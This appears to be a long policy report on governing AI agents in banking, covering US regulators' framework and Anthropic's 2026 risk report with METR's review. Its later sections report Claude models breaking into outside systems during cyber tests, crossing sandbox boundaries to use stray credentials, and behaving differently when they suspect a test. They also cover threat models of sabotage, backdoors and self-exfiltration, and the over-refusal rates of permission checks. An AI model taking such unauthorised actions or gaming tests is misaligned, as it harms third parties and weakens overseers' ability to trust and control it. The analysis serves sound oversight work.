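| Risk threshold | Adversarial requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused |
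|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 37.7% |
| 60 | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| 75 | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| 90 | 73.7% | 3.6% |

The strictest setting stopped all but one of the adversarial requests, but it also refused 499 of the 555 legitimate ones, so an agent could hardly work. The researchers chose a setting of 75, which refused 26 legitimate requests but let 278 adversarial ones through, so a check like this cannot be an organisation's only protection. Even at this setting, an agent that needed ten permissions for a task would be wrongly refused at least once in about 38% of tasks, if refusals were independent.

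Sending doubtful cases to people reduces wrong refusals but takes up their time. In the scripted test by Bhadane and colleagues, the share of actions that needed a person rose from 12% to 33%. An insurer should see a smaller share in practice, because most of the test cases contained failures. The researchers do not estimate the workload in real use and say it needs to be measured in a live system.

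Kaptein and colleagues recommend that organisations first run new rules in a mode that stops nothing and only records what the rules would have done. The investment bank could then see how many harmless reports its email rule would have held up, and adjust the rule before it delayed any clients. Szpruch and colleagues would limit the strictest checks to the agents that can do the most damage. Combining the two seems sensible, although a new rule offers no protection during the trial.

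If the checking software also breaks down, an organisation has to either stop all its agents or let them act unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider stopping them the only acceptable default where regulators require the checks, and recommend backup systems to make such stoppages rare. Under that default, a fault in the checking software could halt every agent in a bank, so the bank would need a tested fallback for that software as well as for its AI supplier.

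## The US bank regulator that declined to make AI a separate risk category

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, would rather extend the controls that banks already have to cover AI. Most researchers who propose runtime checks for AI agents instead treat them as something new for banks to build. On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance on model risk leaves out. In line with Executive Order 14434, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, not machines that surpass people.

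The framework creates no new duties. The OCC bulletin that announced it, *Super Intelligence* (2026), describes it as support for examiners. The OCC does not expect banks to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework still gives banks an idea of what examiners may consider. Banks will probably prepare for questions on those topics even if they are not required to.

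*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were already questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

### A payment agent under the six pillars

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and cybersecurity, under six pillars. Each pillar fits mainly under model-level, organisational or runtime risk and overlaps with at least one of the other two, though the OCC does not use these terms.

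| Pillar | Closest category | What else it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Runtime: which actions the agent may take | Organisational: who owns the agent |
| Risk | Model-level: the consequences of wrong outputs | Runtime: the consequences of wrong actions |
| Control | Runtime: human approval and limits on access | Model-level: validation. Organisational: privacy and compliance |
| Oversight | Organisational: who is accountable | Model-level and runtime: monitoring |
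| Resilience | Organisational: keeping services running | Runtime: containing and suspending an agent |
| Assurance | Organisational: audit and supplier management | Model-level: testing. Runtime: records of what the agent did |

Suppose a national bank runs an AI agent that monitors customers' checking accounts. If a bill is about to overdraw an account, the agent moves up to $500 from the customer's savings.

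For the purpose pillar, the bank might write down that the agent may move money only between one customer's own accounts. It might also write down which data the agent may read, who can start it, and when a person must review a transfer or suspend the agent. The bank would also enter these limits in its inventory, next to the name of the agent's owner. The PocketOS case showed that writing down a limit does not enforce it.

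The risk pillar covers the consequences when an agent's "output or action" is not fit for purpose. The agent might produce a wrong output by misreading a $90 electricity bill as $900, or it might read the bill correctly but take a wrong action by moving the money after the customer has topped up the account herself. The bank can assess both together because either error leaves the customer short of savings.

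Control, the largest pillar, has six components. One extends model risk management to agents. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may adjust how often and how independently it checks a system according to how fast the system changes, how much it relies on a supplier's updates, and whether it gives different answers to the same input. Another component is cybersecurity, where a bank may count an agent's permissions among the things an attacker could exploit. The Binance thieves exploited an internal AI tool in this way.

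The control pillar also includes having a human in the loop or on the loop. The OCC had a human in the loop for the framework itself, which a person reviewed, edited and approved after AI helped prepare it.

Under the oversight pillar, a bank would monitor rare, serious events as well as average performance. If the Ohio agent makes 200,000 transfers a month and gets 99.95% of them right, 100 are wrong. A new fault that affected 40 more transfers would lower accuracy only to 99.93%, even if it left all 40 customers unable to pay their rent. A manager who watched only the average would probably miss the fault.

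For resilience, the bank would test whether its staff can stop the agent, warn customers whose bills will go unpaid and correct the wrong transfers. It may also have to plan for agents it does not run, because the OCC includes outside agents that interact with a bank through the bank's own channels. A customer's personal AI assistant might move the same $500 a minute before the bank's agent does.

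Assurance means evidence that the controls still work. The OCC places supplier risk under assurance, and a bank that rents a language model depends on the supplier for much of this evidence, such as change notices and test results. The placement is still a little surprising, since a supplier's outage is mainly a resilience problem.

### Ranking uses by their consequences

The OCC lets banks classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, by the "transfer of agency" (how much the bank lets the system decide and do) and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is a poor substitute for these criteria. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

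If the Ohio bank replaced its agent with a single rule that moved $300 from savings whenever a balance fell below $100, any programmer could understand it. But if a faulty data feed showed 10,000 balances as zero, the software would move $3 million before anyone checked. A far more advanced model that puts a wrong figure in a draft does no damage until somebody relies on the draft. The April guidance does not count simple rule-based software as a model, so a bank that searched only for models would overlook the riskier system.

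The comparison holds only if staff review the model's drafts before relying on them. If loan officers sign its credit memos without reading them, the model is in practice making the decision, however the bank's inventory classifies it. An examiner would therefore need to check how people use a drafting tool as well as what the bank permits it to do.

The framework also has an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, with illustrative definitions of the tiers. Morrison Foerster lists the factors that a bank might consider when it classifies a use:

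- the consequences of the decision, including the impact on customers and the bank's finances, and whether anyone can reverse it
- how autonomous the system is and how much its permissions allow
- how sensitive the data are, and where the system and its data came from
- whether anyone can explain the system's output, and which other systems depend on it

The OCC suggests that as the potential consequences rise, a bank may need to restrict the agent's autonomy, have people oversee it more directly, validate it more independently and prepare better for its failure. A bank using these factors might rank four hypothetical uses as follows, from least to most risky.

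| Use | If it goes wrong | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal meetings | An employee is misinformed | Read the summary |
| Drafting replies to complaints | A customer gets wrong information, which the bank can correct | Approve each reply |
| Moving up to $500 between a customer's own accounts | A customer misses a payment, but the bank can return the money | Monitor the agent and suspend it if necessary |
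| Sending payments to other banks | The money may be gone for good | Approve large payments |

The bank could use the same language model for all four. It could also move a use down the ranking by changing the system around the model, for instance by delaying outgoing payments for an hour so staff could cancel them.

Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposed score would rank the OCC's two systems in the same order, because it is based on impact, autonomy and tools but not sophistication. An agent with an impact of 8 and full autonomy scores at least 24, while a drafting model with an impact of 3 and the lowest autonomy scores 1.8 before its tools are added.

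A tier's accuracy depends on what the bank knows about the system. The OCC suggests classifying a use before deployment and again after material changes. At PocketOS, however, nobody had knowingly changed anything, so under this approach the agent would have stayed in its original tier.

State supervisors have also chosen to use tiers. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies had published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this guide is relevant to many more banks than the OCC's, although most of the largest US banks have national charters. Like the OCC's framework, it is optional for examiners. A banking group with both a national and a state-chartered bank might have to explain the same AI agent to two sets of examiners who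 use different tiers.

### The argument for using existing categories

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as "a separate and distinct risk category" and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI (a statement of how much AI risk they are willing to take). Its reason is that AI can "introduce, amplify or modify risk" in categories that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk.

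At the Ohio bank, a mistaken transfer by the agent would be an operational failure. If the agent worked less well for customers who bank in Spanish, the bank might have a compliance problem. If the bank used the same language model to assess loan applications, mistakes could lead to bad loans, which are a credit risk. The bank already employs people who understand each of these risks. A credit officer can recognise a bad loan whether a colleague or an AI system recommended it. A separate AI department would have to learn the same skills or borrow the same people.

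Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, takes a similar view. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules.

Morrison Foerster notes that under the governance component a bank's board may still set a risk appetite for AI. But an examiner should not criticise a bank merely for lacking one.

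### IBM's argument for "AI Deployment Risk"

The March 2026 guide from IBM Promontory takes the opposite position on one kind of failure. It defines AI Deployment Risk as the real-time risks that arise from how a bank integrates, runs and scales a system, and calls it distinct from model risk, cyber risk and other existing categories. Shweta Jain, who heads the consultancy's risk and compliance work, wrote the guide with contributions from Manish Goyal of IBM Consulting and two associate partners at IBM Promontory, Miles Ravitz and James Pastro.

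One of their reasons is that a failure in live use can spread within minutes, while a validator's finding can often wait for the next meeting. The guide suggests estimating the cost of such a failure by multiplying the rate of false answers by the number of uses and the average cost of correcting a false answer. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 500,000 questions in a 30-day month, each false answer costs $60 to correct, and an update from the supplier raises the rate of false answers to 2%. If the bank takes three days to notice, the chatbot will have answered 50,000 questions and the cost will be $60,000. If monitoring software catches the change within an hour, the cost will be about $830.

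Another reason is that a test of the model alone leaves out things a live system depends on, such as the documents it searches, the instructions users type and the supplier's latest changes. Jain and her colleagues add that components can each work properly and still cause a failure together. In Ohio, for instance, one agent might move money out of savings to cover a bill while a second agent, which protects savers from losing a bonus rate, moves it back. A flaw that appears twice in a test may also affect thousands of people after launch.

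For these reasons, the recommended measures are for the bank to release a new version to a small share of users first, decide in advance which results should trigger a return to the old version, and keep a current map of which systems depend on which. The bank would also record near misses, such as a wrong transfer that a clerk happened to cancel.

IBM Promontory has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells help with AI risk frameworks and risk appetites, and the guide also promotes IBM's AI software. A new category would require new metrics, committees and monitoring tools, all of which IBM can supply. But several cases support the reasoning. The PocketOS deletion, for example, happened far too quickly for a periodic review to help, and tests of the model would have missed much of the danger.

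These reasons give weaker support for a category specific to AI. Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure was fast, depended on one badly updated server and came from an interaction between old and new code. These three features would qualify it as a deployment failure, although it involved no AI agent.

This also narrows the disagreement with the OCC, which refuses to create a category for a technology, while IBM Promontory wants one for a kind of failure. A bank could accept both positions by creating a category for runtime failures that covers both agents and ordinary software. The two also agree that a bank should govern each use of AI according to its importance, and the guide recommends adding AI to existing categories as well as creating the new one. Opinions differ even within IBM, as another of its publications advises against a parallel governance system for agents.

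### Hsu's warning about category errors

In a September 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu, former acting head of the OCC, warned banks against assuming that AI is "close enough" to older technologies for existing frameworks to handle. He cites two financial crises in which the wrong categories hid a danger.

Before 2008, investors and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as similarly safe, whether they were bonds from sound companies or complex securities built from the riskier parts of mortgage deals. Because the label was the same, few people noticed how much risk was building up. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, banks and supervisors sorted deposits into groups such as retail and wholesale. The important distinction turned out to be whether a deposit was insured, because the uninsured depositors were the ones who rushed to withdraw their money when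 confidence failed.

Hsu argues that such mistakes are easy to make with AI because it only partly fits each of several frameworks. A bank governs models, software and outside services under different procedures. ChatGPT calculates an output like a model, carries out tasks like software, and reaches the bank as a service from a supplier. A bank that applied only its model procedure would overlook ChatGPT's roles as software and as an outside service. Even applying all three procedures could be a mistake if none of them deals with what is new, such as a system's ability to do things nobody designed it to do.

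Hsu describes three ways for a bank to respond. First, it can force AI into its existing procedures, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them. Second, it can start from each use and combine the procedures that apply. For example, an AI coding tool needs the procedures for software and suppliers, while a document search system built in-house needs those for models and software. Third, it can write a new framework for AI alone. Hsu does not recommend one option for every bank, and he expects banks to revisit their choice as the technology changes.

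The OCC's framework is closest to the second way. It begins with the purpose of each use and adapts sixteen existing areas of control, and the OCC plans to update it regularly. This addresses part of Hsu's criticism, though much depends on whether examiners adapt the controls or only add AI to an old checklist.

The AAA example is an argument against both leaving AI in existing risk categories and creating a single category for it. A broad category such as operational risk could hide the difference between an agent that moves money and a printer that breaks down, but a single "AI risk" category would group that agent with software that summarises meetings. The Silicon Valley Bank example better supports a new category, because the many existing categories did not include one for the feature that mattered. For agents, that feature may be the ability to act without approval, so a runtime risk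 category makes more sense than an AI category.

One of Hsu's examples shows that existing rules sometimes do more than he allows. He describes an agent that is told to earn the highest possible return, researches shares on the web and trades through a brokerage account without further human involvement. He concludes that banks' procedures for models, software and suppliers are not fit for such a setup. However, the SEC's market access rule requires the broker to check an order's size and price and the customer's credit, whether a person or a program sends the order. Those checks would stop a wildly mistaken order, but not a foolish strategy made up of ordinary orders.

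### What a separate category would change

A separate AI risk category would probably have its largest effect on who owns the risk. Banks usually give each major risk a senior owner, and a head of AI risk could block a dangerous agent that a business unit wanted to deploy. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* sets a harder test, which is whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human". Naming the head of AI risk would not pass this test at a bank with 300 agents, because one person cannot know how all 300 are performing. The OCC's suggestion of an owner for each use comes closer. Hsu mentions the idea of managing agents somewhat like employees, and an employee normally has one manager who knows the work.

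Individual owners are less help when a failure involves more than one agent. If the agent that covers bills and the agent that protects savings keep moving the same money back and forth, each owner may find that their own agent followed its rules. IBM Promontory would give such disputes to an AI council, a committee of senior managers from risk, compliance, security and the business units. The council can settle the dispute afterwards, but someone also needs the authority to switch off both agents at once.

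Any change would be more formal at large banks. The OCC's guidelines (2023) set "heightened standards" for how certain large banks govern risk, so a new official category might require them to rewrite policies and reports. Fewer banks may soon have to meet these standards, because the OCC has proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. It took comments on the proposal until March 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) argues that the change would give banks below the new threshold more freedom to invest in new technology for managing risk. It would also let more banks decide who is accountable for an AI agent.

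The clearest weakness in the OCC's approach is reporting. Suppose five departments of a bank use the same supplier's language model, and an update makes the model misread dates, so each department loses $40,000. The lending department records its share as a credit loss, the payments department as an operational loss, and so on. The bank reports only single losses above $100,000 to its board, so the board hears nothing, although the update has cost the bank $200,000. The OCC lists concentrations among the things a bank's internal reports might cover, but disclaims "any requirement to aggregate" AI risk.

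A separate category would put the $200,000 in one place, but a label could do that more simply. EU banks must already attach labels such as "third-party risk" to their operational losses, and an "AI" label could work the same way while each loss stayed with the department that understands it. A US bank could add one without permission. But the bank could only label losses that had already happened. To limit losses beforehand, it would need a cap, for instance on how much money all its agents together can move in an hour. The OCC's framework allows such a cap but does not require it.

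A label or a risk category would not help banks learn from one another's accidents. *9 seconds*, which Hsu published as mhsu2112, contains a prototype accident report on the PocketOS deletion. AI models compiled the report from public sources. Ideally, Hsu writes, an independent body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, would have the authority to question those involved and see the original material. Such a body could have established the facts about tokens and backups, which Crane and Railway disputed in public.

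A separate AI risk category would affect capital least. The OCC's framework does not change how much capital a bank must hold, and the EU's standard formula for operational risk does not depend on how a bank labels its losses. The new category would therefore affect capital only if regulators attached a capital charge to it or a bank used it in its own planning. IBM Promontory recommends including the results of AI stress tests in capital planning when the possible losses are large.

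A bank that makes AI a separate risk category could count the same loss twice. Suppose it sets aside $200 million for operational risk, of which $30 million is for failures of AI systems. If it then creates an AI category with its own $30 million without reducing the first amount, it holds $230 million against the same losses. The $30 million would also be largely a guess, since banks have long records of loan defaults but few of AI agents' mistakes.

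### What could fall between the categories

Without a runtime category, the problem most likely to be missed is an action that everyone approved but that has since become wrong. In Ohio, a validator would check whether the agent predicts overdrafts accurately, and an operational risk manager would check that it has an owner and a fallback. Neither would necessarily check whether a customer's balance had changed in the seconds between the agent's decision and the transfer. The OCC's components on permitted use, human oversight and monitoring all relate to this, but none of the sixteen components is devoted to it. An examiner could cover it by also asking what the software looks up immediately before the money moves.

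A separate AI category would create its own gaps. Someone would have to decide which systems count as AI, and managers could avoid extra scrutiny by describing an agent as ordinary automation. The bank's $300 rule might not get that scrutiny, although it too moves customers' money without anyone's approval. The head of payments might also stop watching the agent closely, believing the AI risk department was doing so, while that department assumed the head of payments would report any payment problem.

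A bank can deal with most of this by keeping its existing risk categories and requiring a check before every consequential action, whatever software proposes it. The owner of the payment system is usually the best person to maintain that check, because every transfer passes through that system. A check that blocks a second transfer for the same bill will do so whether the request came from a language model, a simple rule or an employee.

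## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review of it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risk of catastrophic harm. They include evidence that a bank renting a model could not gather itself. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of such harm from misaligned models as low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the argument in October and agreed with the rating, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It did not think Anthropic had shown that the models were well behaved.

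Broadly, a misaligned model acts on aims or reasoning that its developer would reject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition, which applies to single computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it "unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable" or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). The definition excludes honest mistakes, so it would not cover the clothing retailer's double refund.

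### What Anthropic claimed about its models in July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic is concerned that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely. It considers eight ways this could happen, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding a backdoor in code for a future model to use, or copying itself to computers that Anthropic does not control.

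Anthropic's rating of this risk has risen over the past year, although the earlier reports defined the risk slightly differently.

| Report | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and earlier | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

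The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In its September *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Anthropic says it raised the rating to "low" because it was more uncertain after learning of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's argument, taken at face value, still supports "very low", and that the company chose the higher rating out of caution.

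The argument divides misalignment into three kinds. Anthropic may already know about it. It may be unknown and pervasive, which means it appears across a broad range of inputs. Or it may be unknown and depend on a narrow context that testing could miss. For each kind, the risk is:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic does not put a number on each factor, so the numbers in this example are invented. If there is a 1% chance that a model has severe pervasive misalignment and Anthropic would prevent 70% of the harm, the remaining risk is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3% of the potential harm. If the model is good at hiding what it does, Anthropic's tests are weaker evidence that the misalignment is absent, and its monitoring prevents less of the harm. With a 5% chance of misalignment and only 10% of the harm prevented, the remaining risk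 is 4.5%, or 15 times as much. Nagaraj and Lee found a similar problem in their formula for agents, where an attacker can worsen every factor at once.

Anthropic therefore relies heavily on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities a model would need to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. It points out that its models are bad at complex reasoning they do not write down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were wrong.

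### The grounds for the rating

Anthropic does not organise its argument by model-level, organisational and runtime risk, but most of its grounds fit one of these categories.

| Category | Grounds for the low rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The models probably cannot do much harm in secret, and tests and experience with earlier models have revealed no severe pervasive misalignment | A model may behave differently when it suspects a test |
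| Organisational | Anthropic monitors internal use, protects the files that contain its models and reviews changes to code | Monitoring is incomplete, and staff can misconfigure controls |
| Runtime | Agents work in restricted environments, software blocks some actions, and a model would probably have to attempt harm several times | Some actions do damage on the first attempt |

The argument about repeated attempts combines organisational and runtime grounds. If monitoring had a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would catch at least one of 30 attempts about 96% of the time. A model that waited for a good opportunity would make fewer attempts, which would lower the chance of catching any of them, and it might choose attempts that were harder to detect. Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside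 computers. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from doing that.

A lapse described elsewhere in the August report shows how easily an organisational ground can fail. Anthropic uses software filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a previous risk rating because of it. A validator could have tested the filters thoroughly and still missed the problem, which was that nobody had switched them on for those users.

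### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The incidents that made Anthropic less certain happened when models were using tools. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was connected to the internet by mistake. The models ran without the safeguards that restrict their use for hacking, as is usual in such tests.

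Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but this scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the initial scan flagged. It found no further cases of similar severity. The search was broad, but its second stage depended on a Claude model to report misbehaviour by other Claude models, so the search is weaker evidence against misalignment that the models share.

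In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. Because the internet access was deliberate, a misconfiguration cannot explain the behaviour.

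In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The security failure was organisational and the alignment problems were model-level. The break-ins were runtime failures, because the models took unauthorised actions on real systems. Blocking the test environment's connections to outside systems would have prevented the break-ins even if the models had behaved the same way.

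Anthropic had earlier told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration and did not show misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later retreated from this position and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have been handled better. Amazon similarly blamed the AWS outage on badly set permissions and not on its AI agent. In both cases the organisational failure was real, but it does not explain why the agent took a harmful action once it had the opportunity.

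### METR's review

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call their review "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal version of the risk report, which contains material that Anthropic withheld from the public.

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, as Anthropic claimed. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

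In an earlier review, in May, of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

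These reviews resemble the independent challenge that banks expect of their validators, but METR had less formal power than validators do. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

### Why the reason for the low rating matters

Suppose an investment bank's agent cannot leak a merger file because it is too unreliable to find the file and email it. The risk is low, but upgrading the model could immediately make the agent dangerous. If the risk is low because the payment or email system blocks unauthorised actions, a better model changes less, at least until it can get around the block. A conclusion that risk is low because the model's capability is limited needs to be reassessed whenever that capability improves.

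Anthropic's models kept improving while METR reviewed the July models. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. On 23 September, almost a month before the October review came out, METR recorded its observations of the model that became Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged this model "a substantial step" above the 5.1 generation on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

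AI may also be shortening the time for which any such conclusion remains valid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. At 1.9 times the usual speed, a year's progress takes a little over six months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

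It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capability is limited. The commentary for security specialists notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show which is more capable. Tests of covert capability have another problem, because a model that could hide its abilities might hide them from the test.

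Anthropic's argument, like METR's, depends on limited capability, through its claim about covert capabilities. The main difference is that Anthropic also gives considerable weight to its alignment assessments and monitoring, while METR gives them less. METR's view is more persuasive for the July models, because the incidents had shown weaknesses in the models' behaviour and in Anthropic's ability to notice it.

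### Anthropic's response

METR made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments on a draft of the October review, but did not change any of its conclusions. In November Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low, the same rating it had given the July models.

Anthropic's clearest response to outside scrutiny was to give evaluators more access, which it announced five days before METR published its review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The added access addresses METR's dependence on a single document, but does not by itself provide the missing evidence that the models are aligned.

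Giving evaluators more access also does not guarantee that the public sees more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they cannot examine its reasons.

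### The November sandbox tests

A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened, so that the model could reach credentials or files outside it, and measured how often the model used them. Because the boundary was easy to cross, the scenarios tested whether the model would respect it rather than whether the model was able to break out.

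Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results in the middle column below. The last column, calculated from those results, gives the chance that a model would use something outside the sandbox at least once in 20 such scenarios, if the scenarios were independent.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files | At least once in 20 scenarios |
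|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | More than 99.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 49% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 47% |

The improvement over Mythos 5 is large, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is probably meaningless unless Anthropic ran a great many scenarios. With 1,000 scenarios each, the difference would be 31 cases against 33, which could easily be chance.

The test closely resembles the PocketOS case, in which an agent used a stray token. A rate of 3.1% would still be too high for a company whose agents often come across such credentials.

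Mythos 5 is one of the models that Anthropic and METR had judged to pose a low risk of catastrophe. Its behaviour cannot justify that rating, because it crosses a boundary in 39% of scenarios. The two findings are compatible only because most such actions would not cause a catastrophe and the model had limited ability to cause one.

The results should also matter to customers who cannot use Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, the version available to everyone, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards target dangerous requests from users, so they may not stop an agent with an innocent task from using a password it should not use.

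### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a different set of tests, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure is high enough to matter, even though considering the possibility is not the same as believing it.

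Suppose a model uses stray credentials 30% of the time when it thinks its work is real, but only 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will see it use them in about 2.2% of runs:

(0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 30%) = 2.2%

If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will use stray credentials about 29% of the time in practice. A much safer model that used them 2.2% of the time in both tests and real tasks would get the same test result.

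The testers could try to tell the models apart by looking only at runs without suspicion. In 1,000 runs there would be 40 of these. The dangerous model would use the credentials in about 12 of them and the safer model in about one. But this works only if the model writes down any suspicion that it is being tested.

Anthropic argues that test awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments, but lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz objects that awareness would undermine the assessments most in the case that matters, because a dangerously misaligned model has the strongest reason to behave well in a test. This is a good objection to using the average effect of awareness as a guide to the worst case, but it does not show that Mythos 5.2 is dangerously misaligned.

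Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the four break-ins, the instructions described a simulation, and a model has less reason to avoid harming a target it believes is imaginary. An agent that mistook a customer's live database for a test could damage it for the same reason.

One remedy for test awareness is to rely less on tests and more on records of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. But this requires good monitoring, which is one of the things METR doubted. Weak monitoring and test awareness are therefore worse together than either is alone.

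### What California and New York require

Anthropic chose to have METR review its report, but the law imposes some of its other safety duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the two main duties, which fall on large developers of the most advanced models. New York defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

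| Duty | California | New York | Category it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Organisational |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Runtime |

A published framework is organisational because it commits the company to procedures that outsiders can compare with its conduct, but its contents also cover the other categories. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, which is a model-level question. The developer must also describe how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, which is close to the threat in Anthropic's risk report.

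SB 53 lets each developer decide how strict its framework should be. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main safety policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He also says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one California passed.

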